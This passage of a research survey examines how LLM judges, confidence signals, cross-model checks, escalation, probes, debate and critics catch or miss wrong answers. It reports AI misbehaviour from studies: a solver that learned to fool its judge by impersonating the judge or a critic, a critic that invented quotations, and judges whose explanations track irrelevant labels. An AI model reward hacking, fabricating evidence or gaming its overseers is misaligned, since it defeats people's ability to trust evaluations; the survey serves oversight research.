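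Each explanation was R1's full reasoning trace (the text it produces before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation supporting the answer, or arguments for and against it. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Discriminability (d') and the acceptance threshold (c) are calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d' | c |
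| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning traces and supporting explanations persuade without informing, and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw only the answer. The full trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d', at least as much as the two-sided arguments did.

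None of these differences is well established. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 verdicts, so each d' has a margin of error of at least 0.35, and the main results include no significance tests. The clearest pattern is that the supporting explanation and the trace made people more willing to accept answers, while the two-sided arguments did not.

People were poor judges of whether a reasoning trace had helped them. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time.

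*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, a preregistered one with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained an inconsistency, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had one.

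### Two remedies that add information

If people and models catch errors by noticing inconsistencies, one remedy is to make them easier to see. *Justified or Just Convincing?* introduces a method called reflect-and-rephrase, in which a small model compares a response with several others to the same question and notes where they differ. The model then rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps, without changing the final answer.

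On two sets of maths problems, this raised v_bal for all three models tested, by 0.024 to 0.083. Most of the gain came from wrong answers. For example, of Tulu's wrong GSM8K answers that raters had accepted without a justification, they rejected 42% when shown the original justifications and 61% when shown the rewritten ones.

Reflect-and-rephrase did not reliably help with factual questions, where the effect ranged from a loss of 0.069 to a gain of 0.036. The researchers say this is because a calculation can be checked for consistency, while each factual claim needs its own verification. Comparing responses also cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

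For factual questions, the researchers tried a method called oracle-rephrase. The small model lists the claims in a justification, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the small model adds visible notes to the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 across three models and two benchmarks, but raters on MMLU still accepted 41 to 49% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without a justification.

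The oracle method partly replaces one judge with another, because the notes it adds to the text, which mark claims as false, are a stronger model's verdicts. The gain therefore shows that raters use such verdicts. If the stronger model shares the original model's mistake, no note appears, and the lack of a warning may make the answer look safer.

Changing only the wording worked less well. Rewriting justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language lowered v_bal on GSM8K for all three models, by up to 0.080. Adding cautious wording to the responses in which the model was least confident usually gained less than 0.02 and was rarely better than adding it to every response, because the models' confidence did not predict well enough which answers were wrong.

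### When a judge explains its own verdict

An LLM judge's explanation may also misrepresent how the judge reached its verdict, and readers are unlikely to be able to tell. In the exam study, people rated the supporting explanations the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They found them helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But the answers came from DeepSeek R1, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations.

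Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges' explanations by changing a label and leaving the text alone. Five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, compared pairs of summaries and explained their choices. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same LLM, so neither was clearly better. The researchers ran the same pairs under several conditions:

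- The summaries had no labels.
- One label attributed a summary to an LLM, and the other attributed its partner to a traditional program.
- The two labels swapped places.
- The summaries had official-looking badges that meant nothing.
- The judge saw the swapped labels, gave a verdict and then saw the labels corrected.

The explanations changed a great deal, even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That number is hard to interpret because, on the scale as they define it, 0.75 would mean that the numerical representations of the two explanations point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two comparisons of the same summaries. It may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some cutoff.

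A separate score measured the share of explanations whose wording was closer to a description of the side the label favoured than to one of the other side. It was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 0.10 for the other three models. The meaningless badges had about as much effect as the labels on the two more susceptible models. These results are moderate evidence that some judges adapt their reasons to irrelevant information, but they do not show that all five do.

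The verdicts were also unstable. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts when the researchers corrected the labels. A method called proof-before-preference reduced this to 5–22%. It makes the judge write notes on each summary with supporting quotations, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give a verdict. The rate fell partly because judges using this method called 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, which left few preferences to reverse. But a tie is a sensible verdict on two paraphrases, and judges with the ordinary prompt almost never gave one.

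Asking the judges to consider set criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, was not enough. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 48 to 70% of the explanations given under this prompt cited the padding as a merit, compared with 30 to 55% under the ordinary prompt and 15 to 26% under proof-before-preference.

The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals. In it, stable explanations count as necessary but not sufficient for reliability. A judge that always wrote "this summary is clearer and more complete" would pass the test whatever had produced its verdict. A judge that wrote "I preferred this one because the label said an LLM wrote it" might be faithful, but it would fail because its explanation would change with the label. The test detects the influence of irrelevant information, not a failure to report that influence.

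### Why a faithful explanation can support a wrong verdict

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the verdict. If that process went wrong, a faithful explanation describes the mistake without correcting it. For example, a judge may solve a problem, get 42 and reject a response that says 40. "I rejected this because my own answer was 42" is a faithful explanation, but the verdict is wrong if the correct answer is 40. GPT-4o made this kind of error in the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues.

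An unfaithful explanation can also support a correct verdict. A judge might recognise a theorem and accept it from memory, then present a proof as its reason. If the proof is valid and starts from true claims, the reader still has good reason to accept the theorem.

Faithfulness matters more when a developer wants to repair a judge or predict its next verdict. If a judge prefers an answer because it is longer and gives that reason, the developer can change the prompt or test the judge on answers of equal length. If it cited the answer's accuracy instead, the developer would look for the problem in the wrong place.

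## Finding false verdicts without knowing the right answers

A judge's explanation may hide its mistakes, and most of the answers it judges have no known label to check its verdict against. Developers therefore look for other warning signs, such as low confidence, verdicts that change when the judge runs again, verdicts that a second model rates as unlikely, contradictions, or patterns in the judge's internal activations. Each sign exposes only some errors.

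### Calibration and ranking

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error measures how far a judge falls short of this. To calculate it, group the verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

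A reviewer can't use calibration alone to decide which verdicts to check. A judge that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a signal separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. In the bell-curve model behind d', AUROC equals Φ(d'/√2).

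A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it predicted it would settle, and estimate its chance of success on each. Its estimates averaged 62% for the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, but it settled only nine (10%). The AUROC was 0.71, so a conjecture it settled usually had a higher estimate than one it didn't, although the margin of error is about 0.2 because there were only nine successes. Labelled examples can correct poor calibration by showing that an estimate of 62% corresponds to a success rate of about 10%, but rescaling the estimates can't fix a poor ranking.

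### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to get is the model's own stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, and the best two scored 0.103.

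The paper's Brier scores are weak support for its conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The two models it compares, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, have the same score to three decimals, and the score mixes accuracy with calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a clearer warning, with a score of 0.367, far worse than Google's older 2.5 models.

Those models were answering questions, and the evidence on judges is older and less encouraging. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo choose between pairs of chatbot answers and compared its choices with people's. It agreed with them 72% of the time. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 22 points and barely indicated which verdicts people would dispute (AUROC 0.55). The probability that the model assigned to its own verdict was just as badly calibrated, but was somewhat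 better at indicating which verdicts people would dispute (AUROC 0.64).

Jung and colleagues improved on both with a method called simulated annotators. They showed the judge five examples of one person's past choices, asked for a verdict, repeated this with examples from four other people, and averaged the probabilities. The calibration error fell to 9.5 points and AUROC rose to 0.72. Most of that gain probably comes from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. When the researchers replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, the error was still only 11.3 points and AUROC was 0.71.

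In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) criticize LLM judging for relying on judges' confidence being calibrated without checking that it is. The check is easy when some verdicts have been labeled correct or incorrect, because it needs only those labels and the judge's confidence in each verdict. Letting the judge decline to answer is no substitute for this check. In the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues, the models could answer "not applicable" when an excerpt contained too little evidence, but they tended to diagnose the student anyway.

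### Asking the same question many times

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether an answer is more likely to be correct when a model gives it more consistently across repeated attempts. The study used 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, four options) and AIME (competition maths with whole-number answers), and each student collected 50 answers per question. Ding then compared the share of answers that matched the most common one with whether that answer was correct.

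The rank correlation between the two was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The GPQA results show what this means for a developer who trusts any answer with at least 80% agreement:

| Model | Wrong overall | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
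| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with itself the most and gained the least from the rule. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time, only four points below its overall error rate. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the rule cut the error rate from 42% to 28%.

GPT-4.1, which Ding calls a frontier model, dates from April 2025 and answered here without extended reasoning, so current models would get far more of these questions right. A small check on Claude models had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten attempts on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With so few questions, Sonnet's lower error rate could be luck.

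Rerunning an identical prompt catches errors that vary between attempts, such as slips in arithmetic, but misses influences that push every attempt in the same direction, such as the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content across orders for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Changing something irrelevant between attempts, such as which of two answers comes first, is therefore a better test than repetition alone.

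*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the errors that repetition misses. It classed an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy, a popular method that measures how much the meaning varies between samples, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. This is almost true by definition, since self-consistent errors never vary in meaning and some correct answers do. More worryingly, larger models in two families made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If that trend continues, repetition will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

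### A second model's reaction

A different model may not make the same error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Ding's figures look less favourable, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain options would predict. A few faulty answer keys may have inflated that number.

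The two results are compatible because the 9.6% includes all the questions the larger Llama model got right, whereas Ding looked only at questions both models got wrong. A second model can catch many of the first model's confident errors, but when both are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found a cheap way to use a second model. It reads the first model's answer without writing anything, and the researchers record how probable it finds each token (a word or part of a word). Their measure of surprise is

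exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the second model gives each token. If every token has a probability of 50%, the surprise is 2, and if every token has a probability of 1%, it is 100.

On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the second model's surprise detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But on trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty worked well and sometimes beat the second model's surprise. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing it with the first model's was more accurate but took 10 to 100 times as much computation per question.

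Checking whether a second model assigns an answer low probability catches errors that only the first model rates as likely. If both models have learned the same misconception, the second also rates the wrong answer as likely, and the check misses it.

### Escalating uncertain cases

A developer with a usable confidence signal can keep the confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge. *Trust or Escalate* turns this into a procedure with a statistical guarantee. A cheap judge, Mistral 7B, evaluates each case first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence is too low as well, the system gives no verdict. Jung and colleagues stop there, but a developer could pass these last cases to people.

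The thresholds come from a calibration set of about 500 comparisons with human labels. For one judge, the procedure starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often people disagree with the verdicts above it. It then calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, and keeps lowering the threshold as long as this limit stays at or below the developer's target, α. The result is

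P(judge agrees with people, given confidence above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α,

which holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, over the random draw of the calibration set.

On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every comparison. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 Turbo made 17.5% of those verdicts, and the cheaper models made the rest.

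The guarantee has three conditions that matter in practice:

- The calibration cases must be a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will meet. When the researchers calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, the target still held more than 90% of the time. That is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of change.
- It promises agreement with the majority of people, who can be wrong too.
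- It is an average over all the verdicts the system keeps. Agreement could be 95% on short answers and 60% on long ones.

Confident errors are the main weakness. Suppose the system processes 1,000 comparisons with the 85% target. It gives a verdict on 632 of them, and as many as 95 of those verdicts may contradict human judgments. Human reviewers see only the other 368 comparisons, so they never catch these errors. The calibration step uses labeled data to count confident errors and raises the threshold if there are too many. This limits how many get through but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. If a new model writes more convincing wrong answers than those in the calibration set, the judge may become confident about more of them, and the limit would then no longer hold.

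*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adapts the approach from preferences to factual correctness. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. Searching addresses the missing evidence that limits any judge. With a target of at most 20% wrong verdicts, Qwen3 8B could judge 7% of answers to Natural Questions from its own knowledge and 82% with searching. When the searches were repeated three months later, most of the top results had changed, but the error rate stayed below the target on both datasets tested.

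Under a stricter target of at most 5% wrong verdicts, the system could judge almost nothing on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, because too many of even the judges' most confident verdicts were wrong. The judges were small (4 to 14 billion parameters), so stronger ones would presumably cover more. But answers from stronger models are also harder to judge. Under the 20% target, the best judge covered 86% of Qwen3 8B's answers to HotpotQA but only 53% of those from the stronger Llama 3.1 70B.

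### What two judges miss together

Escalation can also rely on disagreement, with people reviewing only the cases on which two judges differ. The errors that slip through are then cases of false agreement, in which both judges accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break its rate into two parts. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on those claims, then

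false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap we would expect from independent judges, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The formula shows what a developer gains by changing each part:

| | Expected by chance | Due to correlation | False agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each judge accepts 20% of false claims, ρ = 0.3 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
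| Correlation halved | 4.0% | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| Error rates halved | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.7% |

In the top row, the second judge also accepts 8.8 of every 20 answers that the first judge wrongly accepts, so it disagrees with the first on the other 56%. Halving the error rates helps much more than halving the correlation.

This formula requires labels. Gorbett and colleagues avoid needing them by using pairs of complementary claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of them is true, so a judge that accepts both has made a mistake, which we can detect without doing the arithmetic. If two judges both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

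Suppose two judges evaluate 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both judges also accept the true claim, so the test confirms the shared error without any labels. In the other four, at least one judge rejects the true claim, so the test can't confirm that the error is shared.

### Why consistent errors escape

A judge that accepts "61 is more than 72" and rejects the opposite claim is wrong but consistent. A judge that gets the pair right also accepts one claim and rejects the other, so only someone who knows which number is larger can tell the two judges apart.

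Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the verdicts can fix this without an added assumption about which claims are true. If we swap which claim in a pair is true, a shared correct verdict becomes a shared error, yet every verdict stays the same. If the judges in the example both accept the same claim in 95 of the 100 pairs, the verdicts alone are consistent with anywhere from 6 to 95 shared errors. For the same reason, a panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

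The share of false agreement the test catches depends mostly on how readily the judges accept claims. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. When the models simply answered yes or no, the test certified 71 to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of that success came from a bias towards "yes", which makes a model accept both claims in a pair. When the researchers set a stricter standard for acceptance to remove this bias, the share fell to 30 to 78%.

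Training a judge to be consistent may therefore make the test less useful, because it can remove the contradictions and leave the errors. In the most extreme case, with classifiers trained on both claims in each pair, the test certified 5% of the false agreement on a set of yes/no questions about short passages. In 73% of the false agreement on these questions, both classifiers had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

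The test also needs pairs in which exactly one claim is true. Such pairs are easy to write for numbers and simple facts. A developer could split a research report into separate claims and negate each one, but a verdict such as "this summary is good" has no equally clear opposite. If a badly written pair contains two true claims, judges that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

### Classifiers on internal activations

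A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and they can contain information that isn't in its answer. Gorbett and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each model's activations to separate true claims from false ones. One version averages the activations for true claims and for false claims separately, then checks which average a new claim's activations are closer to. They then treated two models' probes as a pair of judges and compared the probes' false agreement with that of the same models' yes/no answers.

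| | Expected by chance | Due to correlation | False agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The comparison is fair in one respect, because the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that the answers and the probes accepted equal shares of claims. Nearly all of the improvement is in the chance column. The probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 against 0.25), so reading two models' activations does not provide opinions that are more independent than the models' answers.

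The gain was also uneven. False agreement fell from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, but did not clearly change on simple factual statements. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled claims, while the models had to answer without reasoning first. A judge with time to reason might do better than either. Probes also require access to a model's internals, so most commercial judges can be probed only by their developers.

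Choosing models from different families helped little. With the averaging probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a logistic regression probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair on labelled claims than by checking who made the models.

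### Finding the shared errors

A developer with a limited budget for review would want a list of the agreed claims most likely to be false. Gorbett and colleagues trained another classifier to produce one, using the activations of both models. With the averaging probes, its AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from a dataset it had trained on. When they trained everything on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, AUROC fell to 0.64–0.66, depending on the type of probe, which is a drop in d' from about 1.3 to 0.5.

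On familiar datasets, 31 to 48% of the claims in the top tenth of the ranked list were shared errors, compared with 5 to 18% of claims picked at random. On unfamiliar datasets, the top tenth contained only 11 to 39% of all the shared errors, so a reviewer who stopped there would miss most of them. For some pairs of models, the ranking was worse than chance.

This approach therefore works best where labels already exist, which is where a developer needs it least. A simpler method did better on unfamiliar data. It ranks claims for review by how close the less confident of the two probes is to its threshold, with the closest first, and needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Its AUROC was 0.71 with the averaging probes and 0.77 with the logistic ones. But because this method also relies on confidence, claims that both probes misclassify with high confidence go to the bottom of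 the list.

The activations contained no special sign of a shared error. A classifier that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models'. The more accurate logistic probes, which had learned only to tell true claims from false ones, were better judges and found the two weak judges' shared errors best. Using the probes' scores to rank the claims on which the weak judges agreed gave an AUROC of 0.90 on familiar datasets.

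## Debate, critics and solutions written to be checked

Developers can use low confidence or disagreement between judges to identify which verdicts to doubt, but not to learn what is wrong with the answer. In a debate, one model defends an answer, another tries to show what is wrong with it or defends a different one, and a human or model judge decides who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions the judge could not settle alone.

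The hope is that the judge has to check only the point in dispute. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has a single step to check. This depends on three premises:

1. A case for a false answer contains a flaw in some particular place.
2. The opponent can find that flaw.
3. A judge too weak to find the flaw can recognise it when shown, and can tell it from a flaw the opponent has made up.

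### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two debaters a long text and a question about it. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both could quote from the text, which the judge could not otherwise see. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

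Those judges could not see the text, so much of the gain may have come from the quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added tasks such as maths, coding and logic, in which the judge could see everything relevant. Debate again helped when the text was hidden, but on the other tasks it was not consistently better than having the judge answer the question directly.

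Both studies also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Debate did better, but consultancy can be a weak baseline. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an early experiment whose AI judge believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser defends a wrong answer half the time, such a judge is right about 90% of the time when the adviser is right and 10% when the adviser is wrong, which averages to 50%, the same as chance. In follow-up work with a better-calibrated judge, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

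### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate with newer models and without hiding information from the judge. A strong model solves a problem, and a second copy acts as critic and says whether it agrees. Both argue their positions before a weaker model judges the solution. The comparison condition has no critic. The test used 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

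The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had read.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
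| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. The gain also depends on the prompt, and a simpler prompt cut the gain on code from 14 points to 7.3.

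Five pairings are too few to distinguish these explanations from a simple difference in ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds maths problems, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the pairings where debate helped, so one independent critique, which uses less compute, may be enough.

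Very weak judges may struggle to follow an argument between two stronger models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, this method beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but lost to it by 2.8% and 3.7% for stronger ones. If both advisers make the same mistake, their consensus will include it and neither will point it out.

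Results with human judges are encouraging but not clear-cut. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

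The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its gain could have come from people abandoning mistaken beliefs and guessing instead. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, and at that size 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain (50.6% to 58.4%) was not statistically significant. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

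### Persuasion and peer pressure

A weak judge might prefer whichever side argues more forcefully. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested this in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One copy of a model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms, another argued for a false answer with emotion and complete confidence, and a third picked the answer it thought correct. The judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. These confident errors were generally least common when each side had 90 to 120 words.

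In this set-up, the honest side could not reply or point out what was wrong with the false answer, although such rebuttals are supposed to make debate work. The set-up also had no condition in which both sides wrote neutrally, so the judge may have made some of the errors out of ignorance and not because of the rhetoric.

Even without reasons, an answer can sway a model if enough peers give it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions, see only the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. When the peers' answers were mixed, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong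 answers.

This comparison exaggerates how much easier it is to mislead a model than to correct it. In the mixed condition, three peers already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so moving to six correct peers was a smaller change than moving to six that agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen2.5 7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers when the peers were wrong and correcting 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were right. For the other three models, unanimous wrong peers still changed more answers than unanimous right ones, but the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder.

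Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern when copies of one model discussed a debate before voting. Judges in a correct minority gave up the correct answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

A debater's confidence is a poor guide to which side is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models and privately asked each side for its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides finished at 75% or higher. Even when models were told that they had exactly a 50% chance against a copy of themselves, their estimates rose to 57.1%. These results suggest that a losing debater is unlikely to concede, and that debaters may struggle to give the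 accurate probabilities that some forms of debate require. They do not show that the wrong side wins, because policy questions have no answer key.

### Training against a critic

The strongest recent evidence for debate comes from using it as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the model was also trained as a critic of its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

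Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
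| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer without labels cannot see when accuracy peaks, and so would not know when to stop training the baseline.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. With no limit on length, it won on almost every problem by writing more, so the researchers had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate, whereas rebuttals had not helped the judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

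Another test separated finding errors from persuading the judge that they are real. The researchers used the correct answers as a reward to train the model either to judge solutions itself or to convince the fixed judge of the right verdict. The model learned to judge solutions accurately but made slow progress at convincing the judge. In this experiment, getting the weaker judge to recognise a flaw was harder than finding it.

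### Critics that invent errors

A critic can also help a human reviewer outside a debate. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics to review code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

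Invented errors matter most when the work under review is usually correct. If 90% of answers are right, a critic that reports a fault in 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones invents more than two faults for every real one it finds.

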